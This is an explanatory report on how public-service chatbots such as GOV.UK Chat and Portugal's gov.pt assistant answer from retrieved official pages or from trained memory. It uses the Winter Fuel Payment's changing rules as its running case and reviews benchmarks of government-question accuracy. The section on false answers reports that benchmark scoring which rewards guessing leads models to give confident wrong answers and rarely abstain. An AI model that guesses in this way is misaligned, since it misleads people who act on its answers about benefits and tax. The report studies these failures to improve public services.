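# Grounding public-service chatbots in official sources or in what the model remembers

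## Why chatbots give outdated or false answers about public services

A public-service chatbot is a program that a government body or publicly funded service uses to answer people's questions in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In May 2026, the United Kingdom officially launched GOV.UK Chat, which is part of the app for the central government website, GOV.UK, and takes questions on tax, childcare, passports and many other subjects. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues call such questions "citizen queries" in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026). They warn that a wrong or outdated answer can seriously harm the person who trusts it, and that the harm will probably stay invisible.

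A public-service chatbot can answer from what the model learned in training or from text that the surrounding software gives the model when a question arrives. The body that offers the chatbot (the public deployer) has considerable control over that text but almost none over the training.

### How a language model produces an answer

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked.

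Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and nudges the weights so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. Formally, pretraining minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a training text x. A second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions.

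Parametric knowledge, also called the model's memory, is the information a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Answering from it without search or documents is called closed-book answering. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data.

Training does not store a fact together with its source. A sentence on GOV.UK and the same sentence in a forum post change the model's weights in much the same way, and millions of other texts then change those weights again. The publisher's name and the date affect the weights only if they appear in the text itself, as more words to predict. A model may therefore link an amount with the words "winter 2023 to 2024", but it holds no record that a program could look up to find out who issued a rule and when it applied. If a model names its source in closed-book answering, it generates that name in the same way as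 the rest of the answer. The training text very likely includes official wording, since Majithia and colleagues cite experimental evidence that GOV.UK is an important part of the text on which developers train. It presumably includes old versions of GOV.UK pages as well as newer ones.

### One payment, three rules

The Winter Fuel Payment is a yearly sum that helps older people in the UK with heating bills. It is a good test case because the government announced two changes to its eligibility rules within eleven months.

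Up to winter 2023–24, the Winter Fuel Payment went to everyone of pension age. According to that winter's version of the GOV.UK guide *Winter Fuel Payment*, recipients had to be born before 25 September 1957 and usually had to live in the UK, but there was no income test. A pensioner in their sixties or seventies who lived alone got £500, including an extra cost-of-living payment.

On 29 July 2024, the Chancellor announced that the Winter Fuel Payment would go only to people on Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners with low incomes, or on certain other benefits, according to Age UK's *Parliamentary Briefing* (2024). In England and Wales, that rule lasted one winter, 2024–25. The government dropped it on 9 June 2025 in a press release, *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter*, which also confirms the two earlier rules. From winter 2025–26, everyone of pension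 age in England and Wales receives the payment again, and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, recovers all of it from anyone whose own income is above £35,000. The government expected about 9 million pensioners there to benefit and estimated that about 2 million had incomes above the threshold.

In a written answer of 5 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Winter Fuel Payment*, 2026), Baroness Sherlock confirmed for the Department for Work and Pensions that the payment still goes to all pensioners up front and is then recovered through the tax system from those with incomes above £35,000. According to the GOV.UK guide for winter 2026–27, also titled *Winter Fuel Payment*, a person who lives alone gets £200, or £300 if born before 28 September 1946.

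### Outdated answers

An outdated answer used to be true. Suppose three models have training cutoffs in March 2024, March 2025 and March 2026, and each reproduces the newest rule in its training text. In December 2026, two people ask all three models whether they will get the Winter Fuel Payment and whether they can keep it. The models must answer from memory, without looking anything up. Both people are 70, live alone in England and receive the State Pension but no income-related benefit. One has a total income of £20,000 a year and the other £40,000.

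| Training cutoff | Answer at £20,000 | Answer at £40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "Yes, £500, and you keep it." Right about entitlement, wrong about the amount | "Yes, £500, and you keep it." Wrong: £200 arrives and HMRC takes it back |
| March 2025 | "No, you need Pension Credit or a similar benefit." Wrong: £200 arrives and stays | "No." Wrong: £200 arrives and HMRC takes it back |
| March 2026 | "Yes, £200, and you keep it." Right | "Yes, £200, but HMRC will take it back." Right |

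A later cutoff does not always give a better answer. On whether the poorer pensioner qualifies, the oldest model is right and the middle one is wrong, because the government largely restored the earlier rule. The newest model can also be wrong. The 2025–26 version of the guide, also titled *Winter Fuel Payment*, covered people born before 22 September 1959, while the current one covers those born on or before 27 June 1960. The March 2026 model would therefore answer "no" for someone born in January 1960, who is in fact entitled.

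Real models will behave less neatly than these. The universal rule applied for many years, and far more was written about it than about the rule that applied for a single winter. A model may well mix the two as a result, and its effective cutoff on a given subject can be earlier than the date its developer states. In all these errors, the model learned its material correctly, and anyone who looked for support would find a genuine official page from another winter with the same rule.

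### False answers

Unlike an outdated answer, a false answer was never true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of how such answers arise. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

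Their argument starts from a simpler task, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid?"), where half the examples are valid and half are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model will therefore often give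 wrong answers when asked for facts it cannot sort.

Facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, are hard for a language model because it can't work them out from general principles. It can learn them only if they appeared often enough in its training data. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate on such facts after pretraining to be at least about as high as the share of them that appears exactly once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat, such as Einstein's birthday.

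Public rules are full of details that, like birthdays, nobody could derive from other facts. For winter 2026–27, people could opt out of the Winter Fuel Payment online until 11:59 pm on 20 September, but by telephone only until 6 pm on 18 September. A care home resident on Pension Credit loses the payment if they have lived in a home since 29 June 2026 or earlier. These dates change every year. Other websites copy GOV.UK, so few of its facts will appear only once in a model's training data, but the main rule for the payment appears far more often than the care home date.

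Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for post-training's failure to teach models to abstain, that is, to decline or to admit that they don't know. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

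This would help with false answers but do little about outdated ones. The proofs assume that the training text has no errors and that the facts don't change. The training text of the imaginary model from March 2025 strongly supports the benefits-only rule, so the model could easily meet a 90% confidence threshold and still be wrong.

The other common source of false answers is confusion between similar schemes, and the Winter Fuel Payment is easily confused with several others. People in Scotland cannot get it, though they may qualify for a separate Pension Age Winter Heating Payment. The Cold Weather Payment depends on certain benefits and on seven days in a row at or below freezing, and the Warm Home Discount takes £150 off a bill. Local councils also offer their own help. On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) added a £100 Household Energy Payment for up to 20 million households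 in England in 2027, and £100 is also what each member of many pensioner couples receives as a Winter Fuel Payment. Because these schemes are described in similar words, a model can attach one scheme's amount to another's conditions and produce a fluent but false answer. People often make this more likely by asking about a "heating payment" without saying where they live.

### What makes a source authoritative, and what a missing condition costs

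An authoritative source is a page or record from the body responsible for the rule or service. For the Winter Fuel Payment in England and Wales, those bodies are the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the money, and HMRC, which recovers it. Both apply rules set in legislation. Age UK doesn't decide who gets paid, so its pages aren't authoritative, though they may describe the rule accurately and more readably than the law does.

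An official source is authoritative only for a particular place and period. *Who qualifies for Winter Fuel Payment*, on nidirect, the official website for Northern Ireland, states that the payment for winter 2023–24 "is not means tested", meaning that income does not affect entitlement. This was correct for that winter but is wrong for this one.

A current official page can also be incomplete. GOV.UK's *If your income is over £35,000* says, without qualification, that HMRC will take back the Winter Fuel Payment from people with incomes above that figure. A government analysis, *Means testing Winter Fuel Payment at over £35,000 taxable income per annum* (2025), says this applies only to people who do not receive Pension Credit or another relevant means-tested benefit. Few people will have both an income that high and such a benefit, but the GOV.UK page is wrong for those who do.

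Omissions of this kind already occur in a live service. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). In one test, a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay the heating payment. The chatbot's answer began with "No", but the threshold applies to total income. With £2,500 of taxable interest, this pensioner would have a total income of £35,500, and HMRC would take back the full £200. The answer then suggested checking and linked to the right guidance, but that helps only people who read past the first line. In another test, the chatbot said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due, and it could be far more than £200. These failures happened even though GOV.UK Chat draws its answers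 from official guidance.

Most wrong answers about the Winter Fuel Payment cost people nothing, because those on the State Pension get the money automatically. But someone who has put off drawing their pension, gets no other qualifying benefit and has never had the payment before has to claim it, and the deadline for winter 2025–26 was 31 March 2026. If they had asked the March 2025 model that winter, they would have read that only people on benefits qualify, and they could have lost £200 by believing it.

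### Where the three remedies act

Retrieval changes the model's input. Software finds the current guide and places it before the question, which makes the model more likely to answer with "£200" and "£35,000". The weights don't change, so they still encode the old rule. Knowledge editing changes the weights to alter one stored fact, such as who qualifies for the Winter Fuel Payment, without retraining the whole model, but somebody has to notice that the fact has changed and supply the new one. Temporal-awareness training teaches the model more generally to link facts with periods and prefer the latest, or to warn that its information may be old. It cannot supply a rule that the government announced after the cutoff. With this training, the March 2025 model could at most give the benefits-only rule and note that this was the position in winter 2024–25 and may have changed.

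## How a chatbot retrieves official text before it answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2020. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and its developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, have published enough technical detail to trace a question through the whole system.

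The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype in July 2023 and tested it with invited users, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 people and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that the answers were 90% accurate and announced a wider release. The chatbot became available to all app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity, seven weeks before the official launch.

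The most detailed description of the system is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 7 October 2025 for the app pilot. Its figures describe the 2025 version and may not match the current service.

### Preparing the index

Before anyone asks a question, the software builds an index, a searchable store of official text. In 2025, it kept about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK, filtering them by metadata (labels such as a page's document type). The filter is mainly meant to keep out personal data, but it also removes pages that the Government Digital Service (GDS) considers unsuitable for a chatbot. It drops whole documents, so the chatbot cannot retrieve a rule that appears only on an excluded page. At the launch in May 2026, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) gave a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance,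 though GDS may have counted differently.

The software then cuts each page into chunks at its headings. DSIT reported roughly 700,000 chunks in 2025, or about seven per page. The whole site happens to have about the same number of pages. In the first experiment, each page was a single chunk, and some were too long for the system to answer from (Government Digital Service, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024).

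GDS turned down a Google product that cut text into chunks of equal length, a simpler method than splitting it at the headings, and explained why in a design decision record, *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025). Chunks that follow the headings vary in size with the content, and they let the chatbot link to the exact part of a page.

A chunk can be hard to interpret without the rest of its page. A section headed "What you'll get" may contain "£200" without naming the payment or the winter it covers. GOV.UK Chat therefore keeps each chunk with the headings above it and a description of the page.

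Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The vector for "Can I get help with my heating bill?" should therefore be close to those for the guide to the Winter Fuel Payment, even though the question and the guide share few words. The 2025 pilot used Amazon's Titan, at least the third embedding model the project had used. Vectors from different models are not comparable, so developers have to convert every chunk again after each switch.

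### From the question to the right passages

The software first checks each question for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then sorts the question by intent, a step that GDS calls question routing. Greetings, requests for advice and questions about official guidance each get a different kind of response. A separate check blocks harmful or inappropriate questions.

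The chatbot can also ask the user to clarify a question. The Government Digital Service added this feature after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because their questions were too unclear. If someone asks about a "heating payment", for example, the chatbot could ask where they live before it searches.

For a question about guidance, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the search returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it. This is semantic search. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

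cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σ qᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

In this formula, q is the vector of the question and d is the vector of the chunk. The top of the fraction multiplies their matching numbers and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the vectors, and dividing by it ensures that only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors typically have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same with two. For example, q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

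A similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the subject of a question, but not whether the passage is still correct. Suppose someone asks in December 2026, "Do I need Pension Credit to get the Winter Fuel Payment?" An old press release about the 2024 rule covers that exact question and might score 0.82. The current guide also covers amounts, dates and claims, so its best chunk might score only 0.78. A chatbot that ranks passages by similarity alone would then put the outdated press release first.

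To deal with this, the Government Digital Service reviewed all the document types on GOV.UK and drew up a set of weights, which the software uses to re-rank the search results. The real weights may differ from those in this invented example, which gives press releases 0.6 and guidance 1.0:

| Passage | Similarity | Weight | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release from 2024 | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
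| Current guidance page | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.78 |

Any weight below about 0.95 for the press release would have reversed the order. But a weight as low as 0.6 caps every press release's score at 0.6, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1. The government announced the £35,000 rule in a press release on 9 June 2025. Until someone updated the guide, the press release would have been the better source, yet with these weights it would have ranked below an outdated guidance chunk with a similarity of 0.78.

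A good scheme therefore has to take account of a document's date as well as its type, and GDS designed its weights to favour current content. GOV.UK's ordinary site search does something similar. *Engine customisation*, a page for its developers, describes how the search promotes breaking news, demotes old news and puts public guidance on income tax ahead of HMRC's internal manuals.

### Writing and checking the answer

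The software passes the best chunks to the language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4 in the 2025 pilot. It formats them as JSON, which labels each piece of data, so that the model receives a chunk's text separately from its headings and page description. The input also includes the question, earlier messages in the chat, and GDS's instructions to base the answer only on GOV.UK guidance.

The model then generates the answer token by token, and a passage that gives the amount as £200 makes "£200" a much more likely continuation than "£500". If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance. The model must also follow a fixed output format and cite the content it used, which the Government Digital Service says helps to avoid made-up links.

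Before the user sees the answer, a language model checks it for tone, language, quality and any advice that the chatbot should not give. This does not guarantee accuracy, since a polite and well-written answer with the wrong amount could pass. Users in the pilots waited an average of 10.7 seconds for an answer. GDS would like to shorten this wait by displaying the first words while the model writes the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its checks.

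Every answer links to the pages it is based on. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three introductory screens, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources. The links matter because nobody else checks an individual answer before the user acts on it. Under "Human review", DSIT mentions only that users can see which pages informed the answer and that the service encourages them to verify it there.

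### How a new rule reaches the answers

When someone publishes or edits a GOV.UK page, the publishing system sends the new content to a message queue. GOV.UK Chat's software listens to that queue and updates its index in several steps, which GDS sets out in *Message Queue consumption*:

1. It checks that the index does not already hold a newer version of the page, since messages can arrive out of order.
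2. It checks that the page is in English, has a supported format and is still in force. If not, it deletes any chunks of that page from the index.
3. It splits the new version at its headings and compares the result with the chunks already in the index.
4. It computes new embeddings for the chunks that have changed and leaves the others alone.

GDS chose this design in March 2024 over a regular import from a GOV.UK data store. The imported data could be several days out of date, whereas the queue delivers changes "near instantly", according to *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024).

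When an editor replaces the benefits-only rule in the Winter Fuel Payment guide with the £35,000 rule, the search can find the new text almost immediately. Even a model with a training cutoff in March 2025 can then give the current answer without retraining. Retrieval also makes it easier to change models. GDS moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude without having to teach the new model anything about GOV.UK.

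The chatbot can't be more up to date than the pages it searches, however. If a department announces a rule before it edits the guide, the guide's chunks in the index still contain the old rule. Software errors can also delay updates to the index. If the error is one the developers anticipated, the software tries the update again. Otherwise it discards the update message, because another attempt would probably fail until somebody fixed the code. The old chunks then presumably stay in the index until someone publishes the page again or a developer puts it back in the queue.

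### Why an instruction cannot remove the model's memory

In *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GDS tells users that the chatbot "only uses GOV.UK guidance to answer questions". DSIT adds that the system asks the model to ignore its training data. GDS does control which documents the model receives. But the model cannot literally ignore its training, because it computes every token of the answer with the weights that the training produced:

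P(next token | instructions, chunks, question, answer so far; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. The instruction is part of the input, along with the chunks and the question, so it can change which words are likely to come next but doesn't change θ. GDS doesn't train the model either, which means an old rule about the Winter Fuel Payment stays in the weights however firmly the instruction is worded.

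GDS also could not switch off only the model's old facts, because the same weights encode both facts and language. The model needs those weights to read its instructions, to link "pensioner" with "State Pension age", and to work out that £33,000 is less than £35,000. Training does not record what the model learned from each text, so no label separates outdated rules from everything else.

An instruction can make a model less likely to use remembered facts in its answer. Replying to a reader of the Government Digital Service's 2024 post, GOV.UK's lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, wrote that prompting had made the system rely "mainly" on the retrieved text and not on knowledge in its weights. Memory probably matters most where the retrieved text leaves a gap. If the chunks give the amount of a payment but not the deadline for claiming it, the model can still produce a deadline.

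Outsiders cannot see how GDS words the instruction, because in January 2025 the team decided to publish the chatbot's code but keep the prompts private. As it explained in *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), its tests had shown that the prompts would give attackers a significant advantage.

### Hybrid search, agentic search and knowledge graphs

Semantic search can confuse schemes with similar names and purposes, such as the Winter Fuel Payment and Scotland's Pension Age Winter Heating Payment. Hybrid search combines it with a keyword score, often one called BM25, which rewards a passage for containing the words of the question and gives rare words more weight. After putting both scores on the same scale, the software adds them up:

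score = α × semantic score + (1 − α) × keyword score

The developer chooses α, from 0 for a search that uses only keywords to 1 for a purely semantic search. GDS has experimented with hybrid search, but in May 2026 it still described GOV.UK Chat as using semantic search.

In agentic search, the model decides whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times. If the pensioner with a £33,000 pension asks whether they can keep the Winter Fuel Payment, the model could look up the threshold, find that it applies to total income, and search again to see whether savings interest counts. Every extra search takes time, and a model that is free to skip the search may answer from memory. GOV.UK Chat's router already lets the model choose a response strategy, but only from a set that GDS has defined. The team is also experimenting with agentic AI for more complex questions.

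Sometimes people need a list of places rather than an explanation of a rule. A knowledge graph suits these requests because it stores facts as links, for example between a food pantry and its county or opening hours. In *TRACE*, Hasan, Cure and Sarkar (2026) tested this approach on a directory of about 800 food pantries in Kansas. Their system extracts exact conditions from the question, such as the county, and uses the graph to select pantries that meet them. It then checks looser conditions, such as whether visitors need ID, against the text of each entry.

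In a test of 16 language models on 1,000 synthetic queries, the average share of answers that met all the user's conditions rose from 64% with a text-only index to 88% with a graph of locations and hours. The share that recommended a pantry outside the directory fell from 10.5% to 2.1%.

The test suited the method rather well, because the researchers worked out the correct answers by applying exact filters to the same directory, and 700 of the 1,000 queries concerned only location or opening hours. An ordinary database with a column for each might have done just as well, but they did not test one.

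Hasan and colleagues also conclude that better retrieval makes the choice of language model less important. Their results support this for recommendations from outside the directory, where the gap between the best and worst models shrank from about 13 percentage points to 5. But the gap in meeting the user's conditions hardly changed, from 21 points without the graph to 20 with the fullest one.

### Portugal's gov.pt assistant and an open alternative

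Portugal offers a rare comparison between a commercial government chatbot and one that a public body could run on its own computers. The virtual assistant on gov.pt, the national government portal, uses RAG and is supplied by a large technology company. It opened in January 2025 and covers more than 2,300 public services. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared it with a system they had built at the University of Lisbon with ARTE, the state agency responsible for gov.pt.

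They use "sovereign" to mean that a country does not depend on foreign technology companies to keep its service running. Their system uses open models, which anyone can download. The strongest version runs on Gervásio 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights adapted from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for Portuguese. The system splits gov.pt pages into paragraphs and searches them with a hybrid method, giving semantic and keyword scores equal weight (α = 0.5). It then adds up the paragraph scores for each page and passes at most three pages to the model.

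The researchers wrote 146 short, direct questions and prepared a longer version of each with some background. For example, one of the short questions was how to report an archaeological find, and its longer version begins with a walk on which the person noticed some old objects. A language model then rated how closely each answer matched a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| System | Direct questions | Longer questions |
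|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| gov.pt assistant | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B from memory | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B from memory | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The two leading systems score almost the same. Gervásio 70B's small lead on direct questions is doubtful because the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, is the model Gervásio 70B is based on and may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own. The ratings also measure similarity to the reference answer rather than accuracy, so an answer with one wrong deadline could still score well.

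The open system's main weakness was its question routing. It gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have been able to answer, because it wrongly classed them as unrelated to public services. It was also slow on the ten graphics processors that Branco and colleagues used. With 100 people using it at once, it took up to 30 seconds to write 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, in 95% of cases. With 500 people, it took up to 89 seconds.

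Retrieval improved both sizes of Gervásio, but it helped the larger model more. On direct questions, it added 0.61 points for the 70B version and 0.28 for the 8B version, which has about 8 billion weights. The small model given the official pages still scored well below the large one answering from memory. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good retrieval makes the choice of model unimportant. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since choosing from a short list of suitable pantries is easier for a model than finding and explaining the relevant rule in up to three pages of official text.

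## How often models answer government questions correctly from memory and with search

Two benchmarks from 2026 test language models on many kinds of government questions. CitizenQuery-UK (Majithia and colleagues) measures how well models answer from memory, and *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues) also measures how much web search helps. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested, so the scores are a better guide to the difference between memory and search than to the accuracy of today's best chatbots.

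### Answers from memory

CitizenQuery-UK is a set of 22,066 question-answer pairs based on 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, covering 16 subject areas such as benefits, tax and driving. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, turned each page into questions that a resident might ask and wrote answers using only the text of that page. It also invented a person behind each question, with an age, a region and an income level. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers modelled their style on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit.

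Eleven models then answered without search or documents. Seven answered 7,355 questions each, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. Their instructions were to give a concise, factual answer grounded in UK government advice.

To score an answer, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into separate claims and decides which of them the reference answer supports. Using one language model to score another's answers in this way is called LLM-as-a-judge. The final score, F1@K, combines two measures:

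precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

N is the number of claims in the model's answer, S is the number that the reference answer supports, and K is the number of facts in the reference answer. If the reference answer contains 10 facts and supports 9 of the model's 15 claims, precision is 9/15 = 0.6 and recall is 9/10 = 0.9, so the score is 1.08/1.5 = 0.72.

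Mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. These are the results for five of the eleven models:

| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

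Every model's median was higher than its mean, because most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its bad answers pulled its mean down to 0.81.

The Open Data Institute, the London research organisation where Majithia works, has published some of the wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead someone to go to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B's reply to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Guardian's Allowance is for people who bring up a child whose parents have died, but GPT-OSS-20B answered that it is only for guardians of a child who has died.

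The models hardly ever abstained. Abstention rates ranged from zero to 1.4%, and stayed below 2% when the researchers added three sample answers to the instructions. These figures may be too high, because the software that detects abstentions mislabels about one in 150 proper answers as an abstention.

The sample answers also led six of the eleven models to make fewer claims per answer, and the mean scores of five of those six fell. The Open Data Institute takes this as a sign that models do not put GOV.UK ahead of other sources when they have to be brief. But the scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the experiment could not trace any claim to its source.

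### Weak points in the scoring

A language model wrote the reference answers. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, less than half a percent of the total, and some of the rest are poor. In one example from Majithia and colleagues, an employer asks HMRC for money to cover an employee's tax refund. The reference answer gives a processing time of three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with bank details, which makes no sense because ten days is shorter. A model that gave the correct times could lose points for not matching the reference. The references also go out of date whenever GOV.UK changes.

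The scoring rules count a claim as unsupported if it is missing from the reference, even if it is true, so the six unsupported claims in the worked example could be false, outdated or correct. This rule should lower the scores of verbose models the most, but the most verbose model ranked first.

The likely reason is that the judge was lenient. For a reference with 10 facts, an answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 with the average surplus makes about 27 claims. Even with perfect recall, a score of 0.87 requires a precision of at least 0.77, so the judge must have found support for about 21 claims in those 10 facts. Some of the claims may have been different parts of the same fact, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of the roughly 11 extra. Leniency remains a suspicion, because the researchers compared the judge with human ratings on a sample of 100 outputs and found only minor differences.

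Llama 3.1 8B, which also judged its own answers, came third with a mean score of 0.84, ahead of all four ChatGPT models. It did much worse in another test on official British guidance.

### Multiple choice and written answers

*Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on public health guidance. The researchers work at the UK Health Security Agency, which publishes much of that guidance. A language model wrote about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 687 official documents. Each question had one right option and six wrong ones. GPT-4.5 chose the right option 92.5% of the time from memory. Five people who were not public health specialists scored 88% using search engines, but the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on a question.

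The researchers then took 760 of the questions, removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the guidance. GPT-4.5's score fell to 59%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81% to 19%. The highest score was 74%, by o1.

Multiple-choice questions are easier because the model only has to recognise the right answer among seven or rule out the wrong ones. A written answer also contains more claims, and one serious contradiction can make the whole answer count as wrong, so a score of 74% does not mean that 26% of the advice was false. For a public body deploying a chatbot, the written test is still more relevant because users ask questions without listing possible answers.

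All the leading models answered questions about guidance for the general public more accurately than questions about guidance for professionals. On written answers, o1 scored 86% on public guidance and about 70% on clinical and professional guidance. This is reassuring for a service aimed at the public, but Harris and colleagues found that the models' answers often left out or contradicted parts of the guidance. Many of o1's problematic answers concerned the timing of a treatment or other measure.

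Later results on the multiple-choice questions add little because the questions are now too easy to tell the strongest models apart. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on a large set of medical tests. The public health questions had the highest mean score of all the tests with checkable answers, at 83%.

### What web search adds

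CIVI is harder. Liu and colleagues based its 4,097 questions on 576 official pages from the United States, Canada and Australia, split equally among national, state or provincial, and local bodies. The pages cover public order, the economy, health and social protection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two researchers checked each one against its page and threw out about 6%.

Each question has eight options, and one or more may be right. For example, one question asks how someone in Australia can get a national criminal history check. The two right options are to apply through a police agency and to apply through an accredited organisation. A model that picks both but adds a third option scores zero. A random guess is very unlikely to be right, since eight options allow 255 possible answers.

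The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3% of the questions correctly with search. Five volunteers with search engines and no time limit averaged 92.7% on 150 of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the same 150. The volunteers came from the researchers' own circles, so they may be better at finding official information than most people.

Every model answered the full set of questions under three conditions:

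- **Closed-book:** average accuracy was about 51%.
- **One retrieval:** software sent the question, word for word, to the web search service Exa and gave the model the top three results. Average accuracy was about 52%.
- **Agentic search:** the model could use Exa for up to three rounds of searches and retrieve up to ten pages. Average accuracy was about 61%.

The ten-point gain over closed-book answering hides large differences between models:

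| Model | From memory | With agentic search | Questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 78.3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 72.9% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 55.1% | 68.5% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.5% | 62.4% | 14% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32.0% | 55.3% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.7% | 51.1% | over 99% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well from memory as GPT-5.4 did with search. Mistral Large 3 gained 23 points from search, while DeepSeek V3.2 searched on almost every question and gained only 8. Most models that skipped some searches tended to do so on questions that were easier for them. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely searched and did worse with search available than without it.

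These closed-book scores say little about rules that have just changed, because none of the tests reports separate results for them.

### Why one retrieval helped so little

In CIVI, a single retrieval improved accuracy by less than a point. The search covered the open web, and the software did not rephrase the question or look beyond the third result. GOV.UK Chat also runs a fixed search before it answers, but it searches an official index, so the CIVI result may be weak evidence against chatbots of its kind.

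In *Healthier LLMs*, a follow-up to the public health study, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) let 11 models search the official guidance behind the multiple-choice questions. This guidance was a curated collection, a fixed set of vetted documents that the deployer controls. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 80.0% to 97.9%. The other models, except the smallest, scored between 95.6% and 99.5%, better than GPT-4.5 had done from memory. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, rose from 47.6% to only 66.4%.

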